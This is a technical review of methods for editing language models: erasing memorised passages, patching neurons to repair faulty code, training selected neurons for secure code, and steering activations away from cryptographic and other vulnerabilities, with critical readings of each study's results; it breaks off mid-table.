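An edit that suppresses a token in one passage can also suppress it in other passages where it is correct. Hakimi and colleagues collected other sentences that needed the same tokens and that the original OLMo-7B had completed correctly. Five OVE updates made 19 percent of these predictions wrong, and 20 updates made 53 percent wrong, compared with 4 percent for REVS. In an extreme case, the probability of "de" in the name of the law firm Mishcon de Reya fell from about 93 percent to practically zero after the edit.

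This damage hardly showed on the three general benchmarks, where five updates changed accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. In a code model, an edit aimed at a common token such as `return` could do more harm, because so many programs need that token.

The side effects also accumulate. Hakimi and colleagues applied 100 requests to OLMo-7B one after another, in three different orders. With OVE limited to five updates per request, perplexity rose from 16.6 by an average of 1.3 after 50 requests, and was between 18 and 124 after 100, depending on the order. With up to 20 updates per request, it reached 764 in one run. REVS kept perplexity between 18 and 19 in all three runs, but left 26 percent of the passages recoverable, compared with 4 percent for OVE with up to five updates.

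After 100 requests, five-update OVE had changed the weights about four times as much overall as REVS, so making few updates does not guarantee a small change to the model. Anyone who expects repeated deletion requests would need to check the model regularly or start again from the original weights.

### Whether the edited neurons held the passage

OVE's success does not show that the passage was stored in the neurons it changed. If it had been, zeroing them should have worked much better. Zeroing only removes a neuron's contribution to a token, whereas OVE can make it negative, as in the example, where it fell from 1.0 to −1.1. The five-update version made about 91 percent of its updates in the last eight of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, and 44 percent in the final layer alone, which is consistent with blocking the passage just before the model writes it.

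Experiments on small models show that traces of a memorised passage can remain after an edit has almost eliminated recall. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a four-layer model to recall an invented sentence and found that the behaviour depended on one of its 32 attention heads. Editing that head alone cut the probability of recall from 1 to about 0.0001. However, a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, could still identify the memorised sentence. A probe trained on one sentence can succeed just by recognising its words, so their second experiment, with nine secrets, is more informative. Editing with MEMIT cut recall from 98 percent to less than 0.01 percent, but the probe remained 100 percent accurate, compared with 66 percent in a model that had never memorised the secrets.

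Such a trace does not prove that anyone could extract the secret. In another experiment, Rupa and Andy edited one layer of a model to remove the direction that the probe reads, and the model still recited its memorised text. The trace and the recitation therefore depend on at least partly different features. They did not test OVE or REVS.

### Suppression from one prefix

Hakimi and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memorised passages, because their tests could not establish that. Every recovery test starts from the prefix used for the edit, and a different prompt might elicit the passage through other neurons. The tests also cover only 20 tokens and a limited number of outputs, and BLEU misses paraphrases.

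The unlearning survey *SoK* (2025) separates methods that try to remove information from those that try to suppress it, or keep it out of the output, and notes that true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), classifies model editing as suppression of the facts it targets.

Ashuach and colleagues make a stronger claim, that REVS removes the model's encoded tendency to produce a secret. They support it with attacks on the model's internal states. One attack multiplies the state at every layer by the final matrix and checks whether a target token is among the 100 highest or lowest scores. For emails in Llama-3-8B, REVS scored 60 percent for resistance to this attack, where 100 percent would mean the attack never found the complete pair of target tokens. They leave tests with trained probes to future work.

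### Evidence from code

Nobody appears to have published a test of OVE on source code or credentials. It might work better on keys than its results on ordinary text suggest, because only an exact copy of a key is useful. In Llama 2, five OVE updates left 58 percent of passages recoverable in approximate form but only 22 percent word for word. It might also work worse, because keys often break into short fragments and OVE cannot use single letters as anchors.

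REVS has been tested on material closer to code. Ashuach and colleagues print ten randomly chosen examples of memorised email addresses, nine of them from software files, mostly copyright notices. After the edit, the model wrote either a placeholder or another plausible address. This hides the original address, but the replacement could belong to someone else or be another real address for the same person. The tests used general-purpose models and did not measure coding ability.

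In *CircuitGuard*, Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on code. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on 2,000 hardware designs, 300 of which they marked as proprietary. They then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. By comparing the proprietary designs with designs the model had never seen, they linked 275 features to memorisation, though some of these may instead reflect differences between the types of circuit in the two groups. CircuitGuard multiplies each of the 275 features by 1 − α while the model runs, where α sets the strength of suppression, so it is a form of activation steering.

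Similarity to the original designs fell by 80 percent or more at some settings, but often with a loss of quality. For one type of circuit, when α was raised from 0.9 to 1.5, the difference from the original rose from 10 to 90 percent and the quality score fell from 7.7 to 4.0 out of 10. Any α above 1 reverses a feature instead of weakening it, much as OVE can make a neuron suppress a token. In a separate test of whether the designs worked, the fine-tuned model produced correct designs 42 percent of the time without CircuitGuard and 36 percent with it. The rate before fine-tuning was 24 percent, so steering removed a third of the improvement from fine-tuning.

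## Repairing faulty and insecure code by training selected neurons

Output Vector Editing only has to make one token less likely. Repairing faulty code is harder because the model has to write the correct token instead, and often many correct tokens. Several methods try to do this by choosing neurons that influence the mistake and patching or training only those.

### Patching one wrong token at a time

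When asked for the SciPy function that computes Manhattan distance, a CodeGen model wrote `distance.manhattan()`, which does not exist, instead of `distance.cityblock()`. *Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) corrected the mistake with MINT (Model Improvement via Neuron Targeting), which usually changes a single neuron. Afterwards the model also wrote `cityblock` when the request was reworded, and it still used `distance.chebyshev()` for Chebyshev distance.

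MINT scores each feed-forward neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the activation changed slightly. A high score suggests that the neuron helped to produce the wrong token, but another neuron may be a better place for the repair. MINT therefore tries a patch on each of the ten highest-scoring neurons and gives priority to those that do most to close the gap in probability between the wrong token and the right one. If five patches are not enough, it restores the original weights. Each patch replaces the neuron's output vector v with

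v′ = (v + αs) / (1 + α)

where s is a direction that favours the right token over the wrong one, and α is the smallest strength that maximises the right token's probability. MINT calculates s from the model's final matrix by least squares, much as Output Vector Editing does.

In CodeLlama-7B, MINT raised the share of correct tokens from 77 to 89 percent for lines of Python and from 58 to 81 percent for shell commands. These scores come from the examples MINT had just repaired. A separate benchmark of 450 prompts tests whether a patch carries over to other prompts. Accuracy on related prompts, which needed the same correction, rose by 27 to 68 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy on unrelated prompts shifted by 5 to 16 points.

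Gu and colleagues also patched randomly chosen neurons. This consistently fixed the original mistake but raised accuracy on related prompts by less than one point. A successful repair is therefore no evidence that the patched neuron caused the mistake. The choice of neuron does affect how well a repair generalises, although using the gradient to choose it may not be essential. In two of the three models, choosing neurons by activation alone improved results on related prompts more than MINT did, but it caused more side effects.

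### STAR and the cost of changing few neurons

The same four researchers later developed STAR (Semantic Targeting for Analytical Repair), which can correct several wrong tokens together. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, disable each layer in turn and select the layers where this changes the loss most. Within those layers, they choose neurons by the same product of activation and gradient. They then calculate a weight change D that would move the layer's output in the direction s, and use it to guide a short training run. Their update simplifies to

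W ← W − η|D| ⊙ sign(G)

where W is the matrix of output vectors, G is the gradient of the loss, η is the step size and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The gradient sets the direction of each change and D sets its size. If an entry of D is −0.5 and the gradient there is 0.02, the weight falls by 0.5η.

On the Python task, CodeLlama-7B got 95 percent of tokens right after STAR, compared with 83 percent after MINT and 91 percent after ordinary gradient descent. With OpenCoder-8B, STAR and gradient descent both reached 99.7 percent, so STAR's extra calculation did not improve accuracy. STAR took about 1.2 seconds per failure when it repaired failures one at a time, and MINT took 2.7 seconds.

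The table shows side effects in CodeLlama-7B on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Effect on related prompts | Stability of unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.988 | 0.039 |
| STAR | 0.925 | 0.114 |
| STAR, selected layers | 0.459 | 0.586 |
| STAR, selected neurons | 0.011 | 0.987 |
| MINT | 0.007 | 0.993 |

The most selective versions preserved behaviour on unrelated prompts, but their repairs also had little effect on related ones. In the original paper, MINT had scored 0.300 for its effect on related prompts. The later experiments limited the size of every update, which may explain the difference.

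Repairs can also cause new mistakes. In one shell command, STAR corrected a file name from `script.sh` to `job.sh`, but the model then wrote `job` in place of the option `nodes`, which it had got right before.

### Whether the blamed neurons are the ones to patch

In *Mind the Gaps*, published in October 2026, Gu, Zhang and colleagues tested an assumption behind their earlier methods, that the neurons most responsible for a failure are also the best ones to repair. They calculated the patch that would correct all the wrong tokens in an answer if every neuron in a layer could change. They then compared the neurons that contributed most to this patch with those that an attribution score ranked as most responsible for the failure. The two sets shared only 15 to 20 percent of their combined members, compared with about 2 percent for unrelated sets. The neurons with high attribution scores already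 push strongly for or against the right token, whereas a neuron can contribute to a repair if it is active at the right moment.

Many different sets of neurons could support the same repair, so the low overlap does not prove that attribution is a poor way to choose them. Comparing the finished repairs is more informative. The group's new method, ASTRA, scores a neuron by its direct contribution to the gap between the right and wrong tokens, without using a gradient. With neurons selected by ASTRA's score, OpenCoder-8B passed the tests on 61 percent of Python tasks, compared with 25 and 28 percent for two gradient-based scores using the same type of patch and number of neurons. In OxCoder-9B, however, results with the three scores did not differ significantly.

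ASTRA and STAR were tested on three models, using Python and Rust tasks that needed a library feature that had changed. Overall, 66.7 percent of answers passed after repair with ASTRA, 48.4 percent after repair with STAR and 20.1 percent without repair. Each repair used a reference solution to a reworded version of the test task. The scores therefore show that a model can learn the solution to one task, but they do not show whether it can use the changed feature in a different program.

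### Editing a sparser copy of a layer

Because one neuron commonly serves several features, even a patch to a well-chosen neuron can disturb other behaviour. Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026), in *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*, try to avoid this with TCPE (TransCoder-based Precise Editing). They replace one feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the layer while keeping very few of its neurons active at once:

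z = ReLU(W_enc h), output = W_dec z

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the training loss penalises both imitation errors and activity in z. In CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, the replaced layer had 11,008 neurons and the main transcoders had 16,384 or 32,768. For one type of coding error, only 57 of the 16,384 transcoder neurons were active. Xue and colleagues also examined 50 transcoder neurons and 50 neurons from the original layer without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in what activated 33 of the transcoder neurons, but only 4 of the original layer's.

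TCPE then makes a ROME edit to W_dec but applies it only to the output vectors of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold. An inactive neuron adds nothing to the output on the edited prompt, so changing its output vector could not help with that prompt and might affect others.

The KECode benchmark tests such edits on 600 Java functions that the model must translate into D, a less common language. Each translation must pass ten unit tests. The benchmark groups the failures by compiler message and provides a hand-corrected example from each group for the edit. For example, D does not let a program assign a string's length directly to an ordinary integer, so the correction adds `cast(int)`. The table shows results, in percent, after edits for the four most common error types.

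| Method | Correct before | Correct after | Targeted errors fixed | Correct translations broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 57.5 | 61.3 | 12.1 | 2.6 |
| LoRA | 57.5 | 60.3 | 29.1 | 10.4 |
| ROME | 57.5 | 57.3 | 29.8 | 16.2 |
| MEMIT | 57.5 | 47.2 | 7.1 | 22.3 |
| TCPE, 16,384 neurons | 58.3 | 64.0 | 32.9 | 6.9 |

TCPE fixed about 46 of 140 targeted failures and broke 24 of 350 correct translations. ROME fixed a similar share but broke more than twice as many, which supports editing sparser neurons. A transcoder no wider than the original layer reached 63.0 percent, so sparsity seems to matter more than width. On HumanEval, TCPE left the score unchanged at 29.3 percent, while ROME lowered it from 28.7 to 26.8 percent and MEMIT lowered it to 21.9 percent.

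The overall improvement, from 57.5 to 64.0 percent, includes a small gain from installing the transcoder. The edit itself added 5.7 points with the best of eight activation thresholds. The other seven brought the same model to between 61.5 and 62.5 percent, slightly above the result of putting examples in the prompt.

Xue and colleagues also edited only the inactive neurons, more than 16,000 of them, and fixed just 1.4 percent of the targeted errors. They take this as evidence that the few active neurons carry the relevant knowledge. But editing neurons with zero activation cannot change the output the edit is meant to correct, so the result is weak evidence of where the model stores knowledge. The text that the active neurons respond to is better evidence. For the string-length error, the most active ones responded to text such as `str`, `string` and `.length`.

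The method requires training a transcoder for each layer it edits, and nobody has tested how well it works with repeated edits. Xue and colleagues present it mainly as a tool for understanding edits, not for making large numbers of them.

### Training neurons chosen by a security judgement

These repairs all start from a known mistake and its correction. GoodVibe instead tries to change a habit, writing insecure code when the user has not mentioned security. Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GoodVibe*, show a model secure and insecure snippets and ask it to label each one 0 or 1. They then score every neuron by the average size of its gradient:

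score of neuron i = average of |∂L/∂aᵢ|

where L is the loss on the label and aᵢ is the neuron's output. GoodVibe uses "neuron" broadly, for any output of a weight matrix, including those in attention. It selects the 50 highest-scoring neurons in each matrix.

GoodVibe's score can rank neurons quite differently from MINT's. A neuron with an activation of 0 and a gradient of 4 scores 4 in GoodVibe but 0 in MINT, while one with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 1 scores 1 in GoodVibe and 3 in MINT. GoodVibe's score makes sense for training, since a neuron that contributes nothing now might still be able to change the answer.

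The next step groups the selected neurons in each matrix by the similarity of their gradients, using k-means clustering. The model then trains on secure programs with all its other weights frozen, and every neuron in a cluster receives the same update:

ΔW = ZU

Here each row of U is the trained update for one cluster, and Z records which neurons belong to each cluster. If neurons 7 and 12 share a cluster, training adds the same row of numbers to rows 7 and 12 of W. In CodeLlama-7B, this reduces the trained parameters from 57 million to 1.7 million, or only one or two different updates per matrix on average. GoodVibe is therefore close to LoRA, except that LoRA would also train Z.

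### Security scores

Thang and colleagues took their training examples from a public set of 4,656 pairs of secure and insecure programs and tested the models on held-out prompts. The table gives the percentage of programs judged secure, first in C++ and then in Java.

| Model | Original | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | GoodVibe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 6.1 / 50.9 | 51.7 / 73.6 | 52.6 / 63.7 | 86.6 / 71.7 |
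| Llama-3-8B | 12.0 / 48.6 | 96.5 / 83.3 | 93.4 / 74.8 | 85.9 / 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.4 / 68.9 | 67.7 / 72.8 | 94.0 / 86.8 | 85.1 / 80.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3 / 65.1 | 95.8 / 89.9 | 89.2 / 82.8 | 90.3 / 86.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23.6 / 55.9 | 97.6 / 94.3 | 90.3 / 71.5 | 89.9 / 91.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.3 / 54.0 | 99.1 / 99.3 | 96.9 / 71.7 | 87.7 / 61.3 |
| Average | 32.8 / 57.2 | 84.7 / 85.5 | 86.1 / 75.2 | 87.6 / 77.6 |

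The averages here come from the individual scores and differ from the paper's own by up to 2.5 points. The paper's claim of up to 2.5 times more secure code refers to C++, where its published average rises from 35.1 to 87.5 percent. On Java, the improvement is about 1.4 times. GoodVibe's lead in C++ depends heavily on CodeLlama, the one model where it did far better than both alternatives. On Gemma-3-12B, it barely improved the C++ score and did worse than both alternatives on Java.

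The average rose from 27.3 to 53.6 percent in Swift and from 40.1 to 54.0 percent in Go. LoRA reached 51.9 percent in Swift and 48.9 percent in Go. About half of the programs in these languages remained insecure after either method.

GoodVibe trains 1.9 million parameters on average, compared with 9 billion for full fine-tuning, so the claim that it trains over 4,700 times fewer is correct. However, its closest rival, LoRA, trains only 6.2 million, about three times as many as GoodVibe. Thang and colleagues also report that GoodVibe used less than a third of LoRA's computation. That comparison is doubtful, because they measured almost twice as much computation for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. LoRA added only 4.9 million parameters to a model with 6.7 billion, which should have added little computation.

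On Java, a simple instruction to write code in a secure manner worked almost as well as GoodVibe. When Thang and colleagues gave the original models this instruction, the published average rose from 59.3 to 75.0 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for GoodVibe without the instruction. On C++, the average with the instruction was only 51.6 percent. GoodVibe is more useful when users forget to ask for security, which is the situation its designers intended it for.

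### How the judge affects the result

Thang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on labelled code and used it to classify each program as secure or insecure. They report that it caught 95 percent of unsafe examples and wrongly flagged just under 16 percent of safe ones. They chose a model over a static analyser because many of the programs were short fragments. If the classifier's training examples resembled GoodVibe's, though, it could classify code as secure because of surface features that both had learned to associate with security.

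The improvement was smaller when the much larger GPT-5.2 rated the programs. The share rated secure rose from 46.1 to 75.5 percent for C++, roughly half the improvement found with the other evaluation, and from 66.7 to 71.5 percent for Java.

The security test also does not check whether a program does what the user asked. In one published example, the prompt is a request for a C++ program that copies a long string into a ten-character buffer, with a statement that this will cause a buffer overflow. The trained model adds a size check, which makes the program safer but departs from the request.

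Thang and colleagues measure utility separately and report an average drop of 1.03 percent over four benchmarks. Only one of these, LiveCodeBench, tests coding, so the average could hide a larger loss of coding ability. The two Qwen3 models declined moderately on LiveCodeBench, while both Gemma models improved slightly.

### Whether security is localised

Thang and colleagues argue that reasoning about security is concentrated in a small set of neurons. Their selection procedure cannot show this by itself, because it takes 50 neurons from every matrix, regardless of the matrix's relevance to security. A large gradient on the judging task shows only that a neuron could change the label. Such a neuron might affect any choice between 0 and 1, including one about the programming language, and might have no role when the model writes code.

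The most useful control trained random neurons instead of the selected ones. Scores fell by 24.0 percent on C++ and 14.9 percent on Java, though it is unclear from the paper whether these are percentage points or relative declines. In either case, about 64 to 67 percent of the C++ code was secure, up from 33 percent with the original models. Training random neurons therefore achieved more than half of GoodVibe's improvement on C++ and roughly 27 to 43 percent of it on Java. Selecting neurons by gradient helps, but much of the benefit comes simply from training on secure programs.

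Training neurons chosen for their high activation produced only 50 percent secure code in C++ and 60 percent in Java, less than training random neurons did. The gradient method therefore looks better when compared with this approach than with the random control.

The number of neurons selected made little difference. On C++, selecting 10 per matrix gave an average of 83 percent and selecting 100 gave 86 percent. Training time mattered more. The score was 61 percent after one pass through the data, 87.5 percent after two and 76 percent after three. Because the scores depend so much on training time, randomly chosen neurons might do better or worse if trained for a different number of passes.

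Clustering saves parameters but does not improve security. The averages were higher without it, at 89.1 percent on C++ and 82.7 percent on Java. The paper says that Gemma-3-12B fell from 84.0 to 61.3 percent on Java when clustering was removed, but its results table shows the reverse.

Thang and colleagues do not report switching off the selected neurons and counting insecure programs, which would test more directly whether those neurons influence what the model writes. They also do not report selecting neurons with an unrelated yes-or-no question, which would show whether the security judgement matters.

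They also limit their claims to ordinary use by developers. Their threat model excludes adversarial prompts, deliberate requests for insecure code and flaws that span several files. They do not test whether the improvement persists after further fine-tuning, which could alter the same rows of the weight matrices.

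## Steering a model away from vulnerable code as it writes

Like GoodVibe, activation steering can target a model's tendency to write vulnerable code, but it doesn't require training the model. It adds a vector derived from comparing the model's activations on secure and vulnerable code.

### Building a security direction

CrypSteer, the method of Lu and colleagues, compares a model's activations on two versions of a program. For example, a short Python program that computes a digest might call `hashes.SHA256()` in one version and `hashes.SHA1()` in the other, with the rest of the code identical. CrypSteer runs the model on each version and averages the activations at one layer over the body of the program. Subtracting the SHA-1 average from the SHA-256 average gives the repair vector d for this pair.

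If the averages are (5, 3) for SHA-256 and (2, −1) for SHA-1, then d = (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The difference from a single pair also reflects details of that program, so researchers average over many pairs to cancel them out.

The repair vector covers more than the name of the hash function. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching to SHA-256 also changed the activations at later expressions identical in both versions, such as `print(len(result))`. Each token's activation depends on the text before it, so a security choice affects how the model processes the code that follows.

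Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, build the direction from a multiple-choice question. Their method, SCS-Code, shows the model both programs in a pair, labelled A and B, and asks it to choose one. They add each answer in turn and record the activation at the answer token. The two versions of the prompt differ only in that token, so there is no need to decide which parts of the program to average over. They swap the labels in about half of the prompts so that the vector does not simply encode a preference for the letter A. About 50 pairs were enough for a stable vector.

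Surgical Repair, by Sandoval, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2026), instead uses pairs of instructions, one requesting a secure implementation and the other an insecure one. THEA, by El Husseini and colleagues (2026), uses sparse autoencoders to search for features linked to vulnerabilities, as CircuitGuard does for memorised designs.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

To choose a layer, Lu and colleagues train a linear classifier at each one to tell secure programs from vulnerable ones. They hold out one type of mistake or one programming language at a time from training and test the classifier on it. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random secure program above a random vulnerable one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best layers scored about 0.78 to 0.82 and were near the middle of the network or somewhat later.

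Wendlinger and colleagues choose the layer where adding the vector changes the most answers to the multiple-choice questions. This is a more direct test than using a classifier, which can detect information that has little influence on what the model writes. For most of their models, the best layers were 12 and 13.

CrypSteer then changes the activation h at the chosen layer to

h + ασv

where σ measures how widely the activations for different programs are spread in that model, and α sets the strength. With v = (0.6, 0.8), σ = 2 and α = 1, the method adds (1.2, 1.6). The scaling matters because σ is 1.45 in Llama but 17.58 in Qwen2.5-Coder. A step of the same absolute size could overwhelm one model and barely affect the other.

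Steering adds a vector to a layer's output after the layer has computed it, so the weights stay unchanged. The next layer takes the shifted activation as input, which can make `SHA256` more likely than `SHA1` as the next token.

### One direction for ten cryptographic mistakes

Lu and colleagues built CrypSteer from 12,000 programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. The programs cover ten types of cryptographic mistake, including broken hash functions, short keys, hard-coded passwords and predictable salts (values mixed into a password before deriving a key from it). A GPT model wrote a secure and a vulnerable version of each program in four different code structures, giving 48,000 matched pairs.

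The repair vectors grouped mainly by type of mistake. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the five models, repairs of the same mistake in different languages had an average similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, while repairs of different mistakes in the same language averaged 0.10 to 0.13. The vector for replacing SHA-1 in Python is therefore much closer to the one for replacing it in Java than to the one for lengthening a key in Python.

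The repairs for different mistakes also share a weak common component. To find it, CrypSteer first scales every repair vector to length 1. Without this step, a few types of mistake would dominate the average, because the longest repairs were on average 14 to 22 times as long as the shortest. For example, the plain average of (20, 0) and (0, 1) is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely in the direction of the first repair. After scaling, the average is (0.5, 0.5).

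CrypSteer then looks for the unit vector v that maximises

(1/N) Σᵢ (uᵢ·v)²

where the uᵢ are the N scaled repair vectors. It finds further candidates at right angles to this one. Squaring removes the sign, so the method considers the first ten candidates in both orientations. It keeps the one that points towards the secure version, on average, for the most types of mistake.

On programs left out of this calculation, 89 to 98 percent of repairs pointed at least slightly along the shared direction, but the average similarity was only about 0.33. A repair with that similarity has about 11 percent of its squared length along the direction, so most of the change is specific to the mistake or the program.

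The steering test used 30 attempts at each of 200 new prompts, or 6,000 programs per model. The table gives percentages before and after steering at α = 1. "Valid" means that a program passed structural checks, such as compiling and making the necessary library calls in a connected sequence.

| Model | Secure | Valid | Secure and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 / 77.1 | 72.7 / 69.5 | 47.5 / 57.2 |
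| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3 / 56.7 | 37.9 / 39.3 | 21.3 / 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2 / 67.0 | 74.7 / 72.0 | 44.8 / 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2 / 69.5 | 73.8 / 72.2 | 50.6 / 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 / 68.7 | 89.1 / 86.9 | 55.8 / 60.9 |

Steering with one direction per model raised security by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points. The share of programs that were both secure and valid rose by 2.32 to 9.67 points. The smallest of these gains, in Qwen2.5-Coder, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

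Steering raised Llama's rate of choosing a secure hash function from 74 to 94.5 percent. Qwen2.5-Coder already chose one 94 percent of the time, and steering raised this only to 95 percent. Its share of hash programs that were both secure and valid fell from 84 to 82 percent.

The simpler method of averaging the scaled repair vectors worked almost as well as CrypSteer. CrypSteer's search for a better component significantly improved only Llama's security score, which rose by 2.2 points.

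Lu and colleagues also rebuilt the SCS-Code and Surgical Repair directions with cryptographic examples. SCS-Code raised security by 0.3 to 13.4 points and Surgical Repair by 0.2 to 4.9, and both gains were smaller than CrypSteer's in every model. In Llama, however, SCS-Code produced slightly more programs that were both secure and valid than CrypSteer did. All three directions used the layer and strength chosen for CrypSteer, so the other two might do better with their own settings.

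### Mistakes left out of the direction

CrypSteer also worked on types of mistake that were not used to build the direction. Lu and colleagues removed the pairs for each of the ten types in turn, built a direction from the other nine, and tested it on the type they had removed. Security still rose by 3.87 to 13.20 points, which is 73 to 95 percent of the gain with all ten types. When they also left out the target language, the gains were 4.47 to 13.42 points.

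This is good evidence that a direction can transfer between cryptographic mistakes, but some of the ten are closely related. The repairs for broken hashes resemble those for weak message authentication codes, which often use the same hash functions, so a direction built without the hash pairs is still built from similar examples. Lu and colleagues also chose the layer and σ using the full dataset, including the held-out pairs.

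A direction built for one mistake can do worse than the shared one. When the mistake was using predictable random numbers, directions built for that mistake and the matching language lowered security in all five models, while the shared direction raised it. Lu and colleagues suggest that combining many repairs reduces the influence of details from particular programs.

Steering with the shared direction made some results worse. In DeepSeek, it lowered the share of programs with secure salts from 68.8 to 62.8 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the share of secure and valid programs for message authentication from 81 to 70 percent. Other problems hardly improved. For example, Qwen2.5-7B avoided hard-coded passwords in only 14 percent of programs before steering and 20 percent after.

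### How steering affects working code

Four of the five models wrote slightly fewer valid programs with CrypSteer. Doubling the steering strength reduced validity further and, in four models, also lowered the share of programs that were both secure and valid. Stronger steering can change a function's name without supplying the arguments or imports that the new function needs.

Lu and colleagues did not run the programs, so even a program counted as valid may not work. The prompts did not specify the form of the input and output, and only 76 of a sample of 500 programs were suitable for automated functional tests. A program could therefore switch from SHA-1 to SHA-256, pass every check and still hash the wrong data.

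The security label also covers only the mistake that the prompt targets, and some of its thresholds are lenient. For example, when a program derives a key from a password, 1,000 rounds of computation count as secure, although the secure examples used to build the direction use 100,000.

### SCS-Code with functional tests

Wendlinger and colleagues tested SCS-Code with CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts in Python and C or C++ that cover 34 CWE types. Each prompt has functional tests, and two static analysers check security. They used the same direction, derived from 50 Python pairs, for every prompt, regardless of weakness or language. The table gives percentages before and after steering.

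| Model | Passes functional tests | Also secure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 / 53.1 | 33.0 / 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 / 78.8 | 49.7 / 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2 / 76.5 | 44.2 / 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3 / 84.4 | 52.8 / 60.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 68.1 / 65.7 | 42.1 / 48.2 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 73.0 / 72.9 | 45.5 / 46.4 |

The share of programs that were both working and secure rose in every model, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. The smallest gains mean little, because in Llama-3.1 and CodeLlama, steering in the reverse direction also raised the share by almost a point when it should have lowered it.

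The improvement was similar on CWEval, a benchmark that runs code to test whether it works and is secure. Across four models, SCS-Code raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 14–19 percent to 17–20 percent. About four in five programs still failed at least one test.

SCS-Code also left some weaknesses that the averages don't show. With steering, none of Llama-3.1's completions were secure on the CodeGuard+ prompts for code injection or log injection, although most passed the functional tests.

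Wendlinger and colleagues also tried adding a comment about security to the start of each prompt. StarCoder2 then wrote secure code 82 percent of the time, but only 14 percent of its completions both worked and were secure, because it often wrote nothing except comments. There was a similar trade-off when they steered Llama-3.1 at up to three times the normal strength. The security rate rose, but fewer programs worked.

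### Correcting only when a probe finds a risk

CrypSteer and SCS-Code add their vector to every token they write, even when the code has nothing to do with security. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, try to limit the intervention. Their method, Mixture of Corrections, has a separate probe and correction vector for each of nine CWE types. At each token, it applies the rule

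s ← s + g(t)·Δⱼ, if probe j classifies s as vulnerable

where s is the current activation, Δⱼ is the correction for weakness j, and g(t) is a factor that shrinks exponentially as the model writes more tokens. If no probe detects a risk, s stays the same. If several do, the method adds all of their corrections. The factor g(t) is there because the effects of steering build up, as each new token depends on text that the model wrote under earlier corrections.

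The probes can detect vulnerabilities that the model's answers miss. When Yu and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to judge whether code was vulnerable, its answers were right about half the time, compared with 79 percent for a linear probe on its activations.

The corrections were computed in several ways, including the difference of means, the probe's weights and a small neural network. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in percent. CodeQL, a static analyser, determined which programs were secure.

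| Version | Secure | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Difference of means | 84.0 | 81.4 |
| Probe weights | 84.3 | 82.0 |
| Neural network | 85.7 | 81.2 |
| Probe weights, always applied | 81.7 | 77.0 |
| Probe weights, no decay | 85.8 | 69.6 |

The decay made the most difference to coding ability. Without it, the HumanEval score was about 12 points lower, though security was slightly higher. Applying the corrections at every token, rather than selectively, lowered both scores.

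The paper's two headline gains come from different versions of the method. The neural network version improved security by 8.9 points, while the probe weights version improved the HumanEval score by 2.1 points, which is only three or four problems. In the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, the change in security ranged from −0.5 to 1.2 points. These models were more secure to begin with, but the results still give little reason to expect a large benefit elsewhere.

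The security and HumanEval scores come from different prompts, as in the tests of PROD. Running every probe at every token also slows the model down.

### DuoSteer adds a direction for correctness

DuoSteer, the method in Yan and Yao's *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026), uses one vector for security and another for correctness. It acts on attention heads, the separate units within an attention block. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads.

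For the security direction, Yan and Yao had the model answer the same prompt ten times and used CodeQL to sort the answers into safe and vulnerable code. The resulting pairs consist of code the model wrote itself, whereas CrypSteer's pairs are rewritten programs. To choose the heads, they switched off one at a time and measured the change in

δ = log P(safe code) − log P(vulnerable code)

with both terms averaged over the tokens. If switching off a head lowers δ from 0.10 to 0.04, that head was helping to make the safe version more likely.

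For each weakness, they tested in this way the 256 heads whose activations best separated safe from vulnerable code. Among these heads, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with effect on δ. The most influential head ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy. A good place to detect a vulnerability may therefore be a poor place to prevent one, which is a reason to test steering layers by their effect, as SCS-Code does.

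Steering only for security often damaged the programs. For code injection, it cut vulnerable outputs from 51.0 to 33.3 percent, but it also cut correct outputs from 25.5 to 9.8 percent. DuoSteer therefore adds a correctness direction, built from pairs in which both programs are safe but only one does what the prompt asks. In the hash example, both programs would use SHA-256, but one would hash the wrong data. DuoSteer adds each direction at the heads that matter most for that direction, and sets the two strengths separately.

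The table shows percentages before and after DuoSteer. GPT-4.1 judged whether the programs were correct.

| Weakness | Vulnerable, Llama-3.1-8B | Correct, Llama-3.1-8B | Vulnerable, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
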